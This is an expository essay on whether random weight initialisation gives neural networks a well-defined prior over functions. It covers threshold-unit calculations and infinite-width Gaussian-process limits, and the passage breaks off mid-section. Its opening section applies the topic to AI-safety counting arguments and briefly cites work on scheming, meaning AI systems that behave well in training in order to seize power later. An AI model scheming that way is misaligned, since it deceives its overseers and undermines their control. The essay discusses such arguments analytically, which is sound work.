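# Do neural networks have a well-defined prior over functions, and what follows for counting arguments?

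## Networks, training and the dispute over counting

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training is an automatic search for weights that make the function's outputs match a set of examples. The search usually starts from randomly drawn weights, so an untrained network computes a random function. Some functions turn up in these random draws far more often than others. Machine learning theorists still debate how much more often, and whether this helps explain what trained networks end up doing.

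Part of a debate about AI safety depends on the same question. Several arguments in that debate, known as counting arguments, have the premise that there are more possible networks of a certain kind and the conclusion that training will probably produce one. Whether they work depends on what one counts and how much weight one gives each item.

### Weights, loss and gradient descent

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 colour pictures in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it enters a network as 3,072 numbers. In the simplest kind of network, each unit in the first layer multiplies each of those numbers by a weight, adds up the products and one more weight, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Units in the next layer do the same with the first layer's outputs. The last layer produces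 ten numbers, which a fixed formula turns into probabilities for the ten classes.

A network's architecture is the number of layers and units and the pattern of connections between them. Once the architecture is fixed, the full list of weights, θ, determines the network's function from pictures to labels. Different lists can give the same function. For example, swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves every output unchanged.

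Training uses a loss, which measures how badly a given θ does on the examples. For classification, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, averaged over the training set. It is 0 if the network gives every correct label probability 1, and log 10, about 2.3, if the network spreads its probability evenly over ten classes.

Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the computer works out the slope of the loss with respect to every weight and moves every weight a little way downhill. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, writes the rule as

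θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η∇L(θₜ₋₁),

where L is the loss, ∇L is the list of slopes and η is the step size. Slopes over the whole training set are expensive to compute, so in practice people use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates them from a small random batch of examples at each step. Chance therefore enters a training run twice, through the starting weights and through the batches.

People reduce the training loss to get a network that generalises, meaning that it does well on new inputs. To check whether it does, they hold back some labelled examples (10,000 pictures in CIFAR-10) and measure the test error, the share of these that the trained network gets wrong. A network with low training error and high test error has overfitted. The test error is a fair estimate of future performance only if future inputs come from the same source as the held-back examples, which is often not the case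 outside the laboratory.

### Many exact fits

Modern networks are usually overparameterised: they have more weights than training examples. A shop receipt is enough to see why this matters. Suppose the receipt shows one apple and one pear for 2 euros in total, and the model is

price = w₁ × apples + w₂ × pears.

With two weights and one data point, any pair of weights that sums to 2 fits the receipt exactly, including (1, 1), (0.5, 1.5) and (5, −3). But these three pairs give prices of 1 euro, 50 cents and 5 euros for a single apple.

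Gradient descent does pick one of the fits, and which one depends on where it starts. With squared error as the loss, the slope is always the same for both weights, so every step moves both by the same amount. A run that starts at (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), and one that starts at (3, 0) ends at (2.5, −0.5). The data and the method are the same in both runs, but the fitted price of an apple is 1 euro in the first and 2.50 euros in the second.

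Large networks have this freedom too, and some of their exact fits do very badly on new data. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, trained a common image network, ResNet-18, on photographs of house numbers. An ordinary run reached 97.1% accuracy on test pictures. They then repeated the run with the same architecture, starting weights and settings, but added a term to the loss that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of pictures. The second network also classified every training picture correctly, but it scored only 28.2% on the test. So the architecture allows bad fits, although finding this one took a loss term designed to favor it, and ordinary training from the same starting weights found a much better fit.

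Ordinary training can produce networks that score almost the same on a standard test but have learned quite different functions. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained the language model BERT 100 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual evaluation set. On sentence pairs with subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not entail the second, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

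A learning method's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer some functions over others that fit the training data equally well. Every method that returns a single function has one, since the data alone cannot determine which of these functions to choose.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian probability can describe such preferences. Suppose a drawer holds 100 keys. Forty-five are copies of a master key that opens both the front and back doors of a house. Five more, each of a different design, open only the front door. The other fifty open neither. Someone picks a key at random, and it opens the front door. Will it also open the back door?

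The prior is the probability of each possibility before any evidence, which is 0.45 for the master key, 0.01 for each of the five odd keys and 0.50 for the useless ones. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if a given possibility is true, which is 1 for the master key and each odd key and 0 for the rest. The posterior is the probability after the evidence. Bayes' rule calculates it by multiplying each prior by its likelihood and dividing by the sum of these products, here 0.50, so that the posteriors sum to one. The master key's posterior is 0.45/0.50 = 0.9 and each odd key's is 0.02, so the back door will open with probability 90%.

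The master key and the odd ones all open the front door, so the evidence did not distinguish between them, and the difference in their probabilities came from the prior. Someone who counted designs instead of keys would get a very different chance of success, one in six, because six designs open the front door and five of them fail at the back. That would be correct if the drawer held one key of each design, but it doesn't.

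For a network, the keys are settings of the weights and the designs are functions. Opening the front door corresponds to fitting the training data, and opening the back door to doing well on new inputs. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, says more generally that a prior over weights induces a prior over functions, which on the Bayesian view controls how a model generalises. The 90% also assumes that the person draws a key at random. If they had chosen the shiniest key, the contents of the drawer would not be enough to determine the probability, and it is not obvious that gradient descent selects weights at random.

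### What a network can represent

For decades the standard advice in learning theory was to use a model no more flexible than the task requires, since a model that can fit anything will fit noise. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that this advice applies poorly to neural networks. In a landmark experiment, they trained the same networks on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures with either real or random labels. A network with 1,649,402 weights fitted 100% of the training labels in both cases. Its test accuracy was 85.75% after training on real labels and 9.78% after training on random ones, which is no better than guessing. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million pictures in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.20% of random labels.

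Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that the experiment rules out the explanation that networks generalise because they, or the training procedure, cannot reach functions that memorise. If training could reach only a simple class of functions, the random labels should have produced a high training error. Networks' ability to represent almost anything does not explain what they learn either. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that histograms can also approximate almost anything.

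Wilson thinks this result is not very surprising, though that is a matter of taste. He fits data with a polynomial of order 150 and a penalty that grows with the order of each term. The polynomial can fit pure noise, but it settles on a simple curve when one fits the data. A flexible model with a mild preference for simple solutions therefore shows the same pattern as the networks of Zhang and colleagues, even though it is not a neural network. This seems right, but it leaves open where a network's preference comes from. Nobody writes an explicit penalty of this kind into the network, and Zhang and colleagues found that their networks still generalised well with the usual explicit penalties switched off.

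In a recent follow-up, *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 networks from different random starting weights on real CIFAR-10 labels and 20 more on one fixed set of random labels. The networks trained on real labels largely agreed on new pictures. Those trained on random labels agreed almost perfectly on the pictures they had memorised but gave confident, conflicting answers on new ones, so the starting weights affected those answers much more when the labels had no pattern. Attri and Guth take this as a sign that networks use no inductive bias when they memorise. This may be too strong, since a training method could strongly favour some functions over others and still leave a great many equally favoured when the labels are noise.

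### The dispute

Counting functions on the same pictures gives a lopsided result. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can match any labelling of n distinct inputs, where d is the number of values in each input. For all 60,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, that comes to about 123,000 weights, far fewer than their networks had. If the 50,000 training pictures keep their correct labels, there are still 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to label the 10,000 test pictures, and fewer than 10³¹⁴⁰ of them get even 85.75% right. Counted this way, practically every function that fits the training data generalises badly. Vardi remarks that most solutions that do well on the training data generalise poorly, and the word "most" presupposes some count of this sort.

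Nobody concludes from such figures that image classifiers fail, because anyone can test one. The inference is more persuasive where testing is hard, as with the motives of a future AI system. The companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might end up preferring bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks, since any of these preferences would produce a red barn in training. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, discusses a related argument about systems that behave well in training in order to gain power later. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the step from "more" to "probably" altogether. A forum post, *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), makes the milder objection that "random" has no meaning until someone describes the sampling process,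 and that nobody has described the one that would turn these counts into probabilities. Defenders of counting mostly grant that some weighting is necessary, but think the unwanted outcomes are more likely under any reasonable choice.

That leaves three questions.

Random starting weights seem to define a distribution over functions, but it takes some care to say exactly what they define, and whether the result applies to neural networks in general or only to a particular architecture with a particular way of drawing its weights.

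Researchers disagree about whether training follows this prior. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes two explanations for the success of networks. The prevailing one is that SGD itself introduces a helpful bias. The other is that good solutions fill far more of the space of weights than bad ones, so almost any search would tend to land on them.

A distribution over functions can be used to count patterns of inputs and outputs, such as "labels this test picture correctly", by giving them probabilities. It is much less clear that "wants approving looks" is such a pattern, or that anybody knows how to measure its probability.

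## How random weights define a distribution over functions

Every setting θ of a network's weights produces one function, f_θ, from inputs to outputs. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) calls the rule that takes θ to f_θ the parameter-function map. The neutral space of a function f is the set of all settings that produce it. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) traces the term to evolutionary biology, where many genotypes can produce the same phenotype.

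People usually draw a network's starting weights from a Gaussian or a uniform distribution, which is the initialisation distribution. The function prior P(f) is the probability that such a draw lands in the neutral space of f:

P(f) = P_init({θ : f_θ = f}).

A function's probability is the chance that randomly drawn weights produce it. This idea is older than deep learning. In *Network Generality, Training Required, and Precision Required*, Denker, Wittner and Cooper (1987) imagined a huge number of copies of one network, each with different weights, and grouped them by the function they compute. They treated learning as discarding the copies that disagree with the training examples. *Learning and Generalization in Layered Neural Networks* (1990) likewise describes a probability distribution over mappings, obtained by exploring all possible weights.

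### Prior, posterior and training distribution

The Bayesian posterior P(f|S) is the function prior conditioned on fitting the training set S. If the labels contain no noise, Bayes' rule works as it did for the keys:

P(f|S) = P(f)/P(S) if f fits S, and 0 otherwise,

where P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. Guess and check samples exactly from this posterior: draw random weights, discard them if they get any training example wrong, and repeat.

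Guess and check would take far too long for most networks, so people use gradient descent. The training distribution P_T(f|S) gives the probability that a given training procedure, run from random initial weights on S, ends at f. The procedure includes the loss, the step size, the batch size and the rule for when to stop. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues estimated this distribution for several small classification tasks. They typically trained each network between 10,000 and a million times from fresh random weights, stopped each run after the first pass through the data that left no training errors, and counted how often each function came up.

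One could in principle do such a count for any procedure, so P_T is well defined once the procedure is fixed. The definitions don't imply that P_T equals P(f|S), so whether the two agree is an empirical question.

### A worked example: one threshold unit

A network with three weights is small enough to do the sums by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either +1 or −1, and its output is

sign(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂).

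The weight b is a constant term called the bias, which is unrelated to inductive bias. All three weights are drawn independently from a standard Gaussian. Each of the four possible inputs has two possible outputs, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible functions.

No choice of weights produces two of these functions, XOR and its negation. XOR outputs + exactly when the two inputs differ. The totals inside the sign for (+,+) and (−,−) add up to 2b, and so do the totals for (+,−) and (−,+). For XOR, the first two totals must be negative and the other two positive, so 2b would have to be both negative and positive. The same argument rules out the negation of XOR.

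For each of the other 14 functions, the neutral space is a region of the three-dimensional space with axes b, w₁ and w₂. Multiplying all three weights by the same positive number changes no signs, so each region is a cone with its tip at the origin. The Gaussian is the same in every direction, so P(f) is the fraction of a sphere centred on the origin that the cone of f covers.

The function OR outputs − only at (−,−). Its cone consists of the weights with

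b + w₁ − w₂ > 0, b − w₁ + w₂ > 0 and b − w₁ − w₂ < 0.

The condition at (+,+) follows from these three. Three planes through the origin cut a triangle out of the sphere, and here every pair of sides meets at an angle of arccos(1/3), about 70.5 degrees. The area of a triangle on a sphere of radius 1 is the sum of its angles minus π, and the whole sphere has area 4π, so

P(OR) = (3 arccos(1/3) − π)/4π ≈ 0.044.

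Seven more functions, such as AND, also have exactly one output that differs from the other three, and by symmetry each has the same probability. That leaves the two constants and the four functions that copy or negate one input. "Copy x₁" is the region w₁ > |b| + |w₂|, and "always +" is the region b > |w₁| + |w₂|. Swapping w₁ and b turns one region into the other, and by the same kind of symmetry each of the six functions has probability (1 − 8 × 0.0439)/6 ≈ 0.108.

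Suppose the training set is f(+,+) = +, f(+,−) = + and f(−,+) = −. Only "copy x₁" and "x₁ or not x₂" fit these data. At the unseen input (−,−), the first outputs − and the second outputs +. The posterior probability of "copy x₁" is 0.108/(0.108 + 0.044) ≈ 0.71, so the data raise the probability of − at the unseen input from 0.5 to about 0.71.

If all 16 functions were equally probable, the answer would still be one half after the data. The same would hold for any training set, because when every labelling is equally likely, the labels of some inputs carry no information about the others. Denker and colleagues used this kind of counting to argue that a network that can compute every function of N binary inputs could never generalise. Each example eliminates, on average, at most half of the bins, so the network would need all 2ᴺ examples. But their argument counts every bin once, however many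 copies of the network are in it. The image classifiers of Zhang and colleagues generalised even though they could fit random labels, which is hard to reconcile with giving every bin equal probability.

Suppose gradient descent trains the unit on the usual loss for two classes, treating the total inside the sign as the log-odds of a +. For this kind of model, Mingard and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Soudry and colleagues that training approaches the dividing line farthest from the nearest examples. Here that line is x₁ = 0, which gives the function "copy x₁". With enough small steps, every run reaches this function, so the training distribution gives P_T(copy x₁|S) = 1, although the posterior is 0.71.

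Stopping each run as soon as it fits all three examples changes the result again. About 4.4% of runs start at "x₁ or not x₂", which already fits, so they stop before taking a step, and P_T(copy x₁|S) is therefore at most 0.956. One unit is a poor guide to large networks, but this example rules out any general theorem that the posterior and the training distribution coincide.

### Other initialisations, other priors

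P(f) is defined only for a given architecture, initialisation distribution and set of inputs. For the threshold unit, P(f) is quite sensitive to these choices. The table gives the exact probabilities, rounded, when w₁ and w₂ stay standard Gaussians and b has a smaller or larger spread.

| Standard deviation of b | Each constant | Each copy or negation | Each AND/OR-like function | Posterior of "copy x₁" |
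|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.035 | 0.160 | 0.036 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.044 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.232 | 0.062 | 0.036 | 0.63 |

When b has a very large spread, it usually outweighs the inputs, and the probability of each constant function approaches one half. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, found the same limit for a unit with seven inputs. The posterior probability of "copy x₁" falls as b's spread grows, but never below about 0.59. Only the ratio of the spreads matters here, because doubling all three weights leaves every output unchanged.

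Even the coding of the inputs changes the distribution over functions. If the two inputs take the values 0 and 1 instead of −1 and +1, and all three weights are still standard Gaussians, the posterior of "copy x₁" drops from 0.71 to 0.57. Mingard and colleagues (2019) give a more striking case, a threshold unit with n inputs and no bias b. They proved that when the inputs are coded as 0 and 1, the number of input vectors that the unit labels 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. With inputs coded as −1 and +1, the unit always labels exactly half of the vectors 1, because opposite vectors get opposite labels.

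Larger networks may be less sensitive to the choice of weight distribution. Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled a network with seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units, using Gaussian and uniform weights with several variances. They ranked the functions by how often each appeared, and the curve of probability against rank hardly changed from one weight distribution to another. Mingard and colleagues (2020) take this to mean that the exact form of the distribution matters little, as long as it is reasonable and the units output zero for negative totals, as those described earlier do.

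The curve doesn't quite support that. It shows how unequal the probabilities are, and two priors could have identical curves even if their most probable functions were different. The 2019 study found something like this in the single unit without b. Gaussian and uniform weights gave nearly indistinguishable curves overall, but among functions with the same number of 1s, the uniform weights favoured simple functions less.

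The preference for simple functions nearly vanishes in some settings. *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs* (Louis, 2025) describes deep networks with smooth, S-shaped units. When the weight variance is above a certain level, P(f) approaches a uniform distribution as the depth grows. People don't typically use such settings, and the preference for simple functions was measured in more ordinary ones. Still, a statement about "the" prior of neural networks is about some family of architectures and initialisations.

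### Real-valued outputs need a tolerance

Single functions have positive probability in the example because there are only 14 of them. If the inputs can be any points in the plane, the dividing line fixes the unit's function. There is a continuum of possible lines, and each has probability zero. The distribution over functions still exists, but it gives positive probability only to sets of functions, such as all those that label a particular point +. (For very wide networks it approaches a Gaussian process, in which the outputs at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian.)

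The 2020 study avoids the difficulty by defining a function as a list of labels for a finite set of training and test inputs. Each list therefore corresponds to many functions on all possible images, and adding inputs divides these functions into smaller groups. In the worked example, the three training labels have a joint probability of 0.152, which the fourth input splits into 0.108 and 0.044.

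Real-valued outputs cause the same problem even with four inputs. If we remove the sign, so that the output is b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, any exact list of four outputs has probability zero. We can't switch to a probability density, as we would for a single Gaussian number, because the outputs always satisfy f(+,+) + f(−,−) = f(+,−) + f(−,+), which restricts the possible lists to a three-dimensional slice of a four-dimensional space. Wolpert pointed out in *Bayesian Backpropagation Over I-O Functions Rather Than Weights* that whenever a network has fewer weights than outputs to specify, the density is infinite on such a slice and zero everywhere else.

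Defining a density within the slice requires a further choice. In *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?*, Qiu, Rudner and colleagues (2023) showed that a function's density depends on which inputs one evaluates and how one measures distance between functions. They also warn that the most likely weights need not produce the most likely function. The threshold unit is an extreme case because its Gaussian is densest at the origin, where all 14 cones meet.

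A simpler remedy is to use the probability that a random network comes within some tolerance ε of f. For the unit without the sign function, the probability of matching the function x₁ to within ε on all four inputs is about 0.051ε³ when ε is small, or roughly 5 in 100,000 for ε = 0.1 and 5 in 100 million for ε = 0.01.

The exponent is 3 because there are three weights, and large networks have many more. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) define the tolerance for a small language model, Pythia 31M, using KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Their estimated probabilities fell roughly in proportion to the tolerance raised to the power of half the number of weights. With 31 million weights, making the tolerance ten times stricter divides the probability by around 10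 to the power of 15 million.

This would matter less if the probabilities of all functions shrank at the same rate, because their ratios would then approach fixed values, but sometimes the rates differ. One example is the network f(x) = v·w·x, where both weights are standard Gaussians. Judged by the output at x = 1, a random draw is about 8 times as likely to come within 0.1 of the zero function as within 0.1 of f(x) = x. With a tolerance of 0.001 it is about 19 times as likely, and the ratio grows without limit as the tolerance shrinks. The zero function is favored because w can take any value when v is 0. Wolpert describes the same effect in larger networks when the weight leading out of a hidden unit is zero. So a claim that A is more probable than B can depend on the tolerance as well as the network.

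### Plain volume and uniform distributions

The plain volume of each function's neutral space can't replace the initialisation distribution as a way to assign probabilities to functions, even though volume seems less arbitrary than a Gaussian that somebody picked. Weights can be any size, so the total volume of weight space is infinite, and dividing by it can't give probabilities that sum to one. Each of the 14 cones in the example also has infinite volume.

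Cutting off the space at some large distance and comparing shares of volume still requires choosing the shape of the region. "Copy x₁" has 71% of the volume that fits the three training examples inside a ball around the origin, but 4/7, or 57%, inside a cube. Neither share changes as the region grows, so the two don't converge to a single answer.

Scherlis and Belrose encountered infinite volumes in a trained network. Some pixels in their set of handwritten digits were never used, so the weights attached to them could take any value without affecting the outputs. To make the measure of every region finite, Scherlis and Belrose replaced plain volume with probability under the Gaussian initialisation distribution.

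Another way to look for a neutral prior is to ignore weights and give every function the same probability. This is one way to apply the principle of indifference, and it is possible for 16 functions, or for any finite list of inputs with a finite set of labels. But as in the worked example, the learner then can't infer anything about new inputs from any amount of training data.

A typical space of real-valued functions on infinitely many inputs has no uniform probability distribution. The natural meaning of "uniform" here is that adding the same fixed function to every member of a set leaves the set's probability unchanged. Such a space has infinitely many mutually perpendicular directions. Along each one, place a ball of radius 1/4 with its centre half a unit from the origin. These balls don't touch, and they must have equal probability because they are shifted copies of each other. If that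 probability were positive, their total probability would be infinite. If it were zero, the whole space would have probability zero instead of one, because in the usual cases countably many such balls cover it.

Restricting the outputs to a range such as 0 to 1 allows a distribution that one might call uniform, in which the output at every input is drawn independently and uniformly from that range. Knowing the outputs at a million inputs would then not help predict the next one. Almost every function drawn this way also jumps wildly between neighbouring inputs. Standard networks cannot compute such functions, because their raw outputs vary continuously with their inputs.

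## The infinite-width limit: random networks as Gaussian processes

For the threshold unit with three weights, the areas of a few regions on a sphere determined the function prior. Nobody can compute the corresponding regions for a network with a million weights. But the prior becomes simple again when the layers are very wide, and in the limit of infinite width a mean and a kernel describe it completely.

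This limit is a Gaussian process, so the outputs at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The mean is the average output at each input, which is zero for the networks below. The kernel K(x, x′) is the covariance between the outputs at x and x′ over random draws of the weights. When both outputs have variance 1, the kernel is their correlation. A value near 1 then means that a random network almost always gives x and x′ nearly the same output, while a value of 0 means that the two outputs are independent.

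### One hidden layer

Consider a network with one hidden layer of n units and a single output,

f(x) = √(2/n) × [a₁ relu(w₁·x) + … + aₙ relu(wₙ·x)].

The function relu(z) equals z if z is positive and zero otherwise. The vector wᵢ holds the incoming weights of unit i, and aᵢ is its outgoing weight. All the weights are independent standard Gaussians, and there are no biases.

When the input x is fixed and the weights are drawn at random, each unit contributes one random term to the sum. The terms are independent because no two units share a weight, and they all have the same distribution. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many such terms, divided by the square root of their number, is approximately Gaussian if each term has finite variance. So f(x) is close to Gaussian when n is large, even though a single term is far from Gaussian, being exactly zero half the time.

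The same reasoning works for two inputs at once. A unit's contributions to f(x) and f(x′) are dependent because they come from the same weights, but these pairs of contributions are independent across units. By the multidimensional central limit theorem, f(x) and f(x′) are therefore jointly Gaussian in the limit. The same holds for any finite list of inputs, which is the definition of a Gaussian process.

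The statistician Radford Neal made this argument in the 1990s. *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Neal, 2022) adds that each weight into the output shrinks to zero in the limit, so no single hidden unit matters. This follows from the factor √(2/n), which amounts to giving the outgoing weights a variance of 2/n. Without the division by n, the output variance would grow in proportion to width. If the weight variance shrank faster than 1/n, the network would tend to the zero function. The 2 compensates for relu, which halves the variance.

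In *Computing with infinite networks*, Williams called Neal's argument an existence proof because it shows that a limiting Gaussian process exists without giving its kernel. Williams then calculated the kernel for some activation functions. An activation function, such as relu, is the function a unit applies to its total, and it affects what typical random functions look like. According to Neal, smooth units produce smooth random functions, while units that jump between values produce functions as jagged as the path of a particle in Brownian motion.

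### Two inputs at 60 degrees

For relu, the kernel takes only a little geometry. Suppose that x and x′ both have length 1 and that the angle between them is t, in radians. The covariance of the outputs is then twice the average of relu(w·x) × relu(w·x′) over Gaussian w. Only the part of w that lies in the plane of x and x′ affects this product. Its direction is uniform around the circle, its squared length averages 2, and the product is positive only when the direction is within 90 degrees of both inputs. Those directions form an arc of length π − t, and integrating over it gives

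K(t) = (sin t + (π − t) cos t)/π.

Identical inputs have correlation 1, inputs at right angles have correlation 1/π (about 0.318), and opposite inputs have correlation 0 because no hidden unit is active on both. For inputs at 60 degrees, sin t is about 0.866 and (π − t) cos t is about 1.047, so the correlation is about 0.609.

Two zero-mean Gaussians with correlation ρ have the same sign with probability 1 − arccos(ρ)/π, about 0.71 here. If the label is the sign of the output, a random wide network therefore gives these two inputs the same label about 71% of the time, compared with 50% under a uniform distribution over labellings.

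Suppose we observe f(x) = 1. Then f(x′) is still Gaussian, but its mean rises from 0 to 0.609 and its variance falls from 1 to 1 − 0.609², or about 0.629.

The connection to the function prior P(f) is clearer with three inputs, placed in a plane at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. Under a uniform prior, each of the eight possible labellings would have probability 0.125. Under the Gaussian process, (+, +, +) has probability 0.238 and (+, −, +) has probability 0.029, so the constant labelling is about eight times as likely as the alternating one. If the two outer inputs are labelled +, the middle one is + with probability 0.89. For more than three inputs, the probability of a labelling generally has no simple formula, but it can be estimated numerically.

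### The posterior for any training set

For real-valued outputs, the whole posterior has a formula. Let y be the list of m training outputs, K_S the m-by-m table of kernel values between the training inputs, k* the list of kernel values between a new input x* and each training input, and s² the variance of any noise in the training outputs. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, give the standard result that the output at x* is Gaussian with

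mean = k*ᵀ (K_S + s²I)⁻¹ y,

variance = K(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ (K_S + s²I)⁻¹ k*,

where I is the identity matrix. With one noiseless observation of 1 at 60 degrees from x*, these formulas reduce to 0.609 and 1 − 0.609², as before.

The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the training outputs, with weights that depend only on the kernel. The posterior variance does not depend on the training outputs. In the three-input example, if both outer inputs have output 1, the mean in the middle is 1.10 and the variance is 0.33. If their outputs are 1 and −1 instead, the mean is 0 but the variance is still 0.33. The kernel is fixed before any data arrive, so the data never change which inputs count as similar. This helps explain why, as David MacKay remarked, a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel cannot learn hidden features.

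A finite network has no ordinary density over a list of outputs longer than its number of weights. Infinite width removes this problem too. The relu process has infinitely many hidden units, so any finite list of outputs has an ordinary Gaussian density as long as no two inputs point in the same or opposite directions.

The formulas save a lot of computation. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, compared them with a slow but reliable method that samples a finite network's weights from their posterior. The predictions agreed closely. On a dataset of 100 points, the sampling took 44 hours on ten processor cores, while the Gaussian process calculation took seconds.

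### Deeper networks

Each further layer changes the kernel in the same way. If φ is the activation function, Lee and colleagues write the kernel after layer l as

Kˡ(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(u)φ(v)],

where σ_b² is the variance of the biases and σ_w² is the variance of the weights times the width of the layer below. The numbers u and v are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, and their variances and covariance come from the kernel one layer down. The recursion starts from K⁰(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w²(x·x′)/d, where d is the number of values in each input.

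So the calculation for a pair of inputs needs only three numbers at each layer, the two variances and the covariance, however many weights the network has. For ReLU without biases and with σ_w² = 2 in the later layers, each layer applies the formula for K(t) again. Two inputs at 60 degrees start with correlation 0.5, which rises to 0.609 after the first hidden layer and 0.684 after the second.

Lee and colleagues justified the recursion by letting the first layer become infinitely wide, then the second, and so on. Each layer then receives exactly Gaussian values from the one below, and the central limit theorem applies as before. In a real network, however, every layer is finite, so the values from below are only approximately Gaussian, and the units in a layer depend slightly on each other because they share inputs. Matthews and colleagues warned that these small errors might build up from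 layer to layer, but they proved that the limit still holds when all the layers widen together, for Gaussian weights and continuous activation functions that grow at most linearly.

*Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes* (Hanin, 2021) probably gives the clearest proof. Given the outputs of every unit in one layer, the weighted sums computed by the next layer's units are independent and approximately Gaussian, because each unit has its own independent weights. The covariance between one unit's sums for two inputs is an average over the units in the earlier layer, and it varies from one draw of the weights to another. As the earlier layer widens, this average converges to a fixed value, even though the units it averages over are not quite independent. The next layer's units depended on each other only through this average, so in the limit they are independent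 even when the earlier layer's outputs are not given.

Hanin's theorem allows any weight distribution with mean zero, the right variance and finite higher moments. This helps explain why larger networks seem less sensitive than a single unit to the choice between Gaussian and uniform weights. In the later layers of a very wide network, only the variance of the weights matters. The first layer is an exception because the number of inputs stays fixed, so there is no large sum to average out the other details of the distribution. Biases are also an exception, and Hanin assumes they are Gaussian.

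### Other architectures and the limits of the theorem

Modern networks do more than pass values through fully connected layers. A recurrent network, for example, reads a sentence word by word and applies the same weights at every step. The simple argument fails here because, after the first step, the weights used at each step are not independent of the previous step's results.

Yang (2019), in *Tensor Programs I*, solved this by treating a network as a program made of a few basic operations, such as multiplying by a random matrix, adding vectors and applying a function to each coordinate. A theorem about such programs covers recurrent and convolutional networks, attention and the common normalisation steps, in any combination, so it includes versions of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Yang tested the prediction by drawing 100,000 random recurrent networks with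 1,000 units each and giving each network two sentences, one of seven words and one of nine. The joint distribution of the two final outputs matched the predicted Gaussian.

These theorems assume independent random weights with finite variance that scales as one over the width. If the outgoing weights of a one-layer network instead come from a Cauchy distribution, whose heavy tails give it infinite variance, a few hidden units can dominate the output however wide the network is. Neal showed that with suitable scaling the prior still converges, but to a non-Gaussian limit in which individual units continue to matter. *Random ReLU Neural Networks as Non-Gaussian Processes* (2024) likewise finds that wide ReLU networks can have Gaussian or non-Gaussian limits, depending on the weight distribution. Keeping one layer narrow or making the weights strongly dependent can also prevent a Gaussian limit.

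Depth stays fixed while the width grows. If both grow together the behaviour can be different, and Hanin describes that case as poorly understood.

The basic result also covers only the outputs at finitely many inputs. This is enough for any particular training and test set, but not for properties such as continuity, which involve all inputs at once. Hanin removes this limitation for fully connected networks by proving that the entire random function converges on any closed and bounded region of inputs.

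### A well-defined prior that hardly generalises

A prior can be explicit without being useful, but these priors do support learning. Lee and colleagues used their Gaussian processes to classify pictures. They coded the labels as numbers and chose the depth and variances using held-out examples. With relu, the process reached 98.75% test accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, after 50,000 training pictures, and 55.66% on CIFAR-10 after 45,000. Guessing would score about 10% on either task, and the process exceeded this even though the underlying architecture ignores which pixels are neighbours.

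But accuracy fell to chance when the kernel was very deep and the variances were badly chosen. In many such cases the kernel approached the same value for every pair of distinct inputs. The differences between pairs, which carried all the information about the pictures, eventually became too small for the computer to represent.

Deep priors can also fail because their outputs on different inputs become unrelated. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) worked out when this happens for networks with zero biases and weight variances that keep the variance of every output at 1. Their inputs all have the same length, and none is a multiple of another. In this setting, the outputs become uncorrelated as depth grows exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and has mean zero under a standard Gaussian.

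The proof follows a correlation ρ from one layer to the next. After one more layer it becomes

C(ρ) = c₀ + c₁ρ + c₂ρ² + …,

where the coefficients depend on the activation function, are never negative and add up to 1. The constant c₀ is the square of the activation function's mean, divided by the mean of its square. If the mean is zero, c₀ vanishes and ρ = 0 stays at 0. Nonlinearity puts some of the weight on higher powers of ρ, which are smaller in size than ρ itself, so every layer brings the correlation closer to zero. If the activation function is just φ(z) = z, the correlation never changes. And if the mean is not zero, even uncorrelated inputs come out positively correlated, so the correlation cannot die away.

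Relu has a mean of 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Subtracting that constant from every unit's output gives a shifted relu with mean zero. The table shows the recursion applied to two inputs 60 degrees apart, with the weights rescaled to keep the variance at 1.

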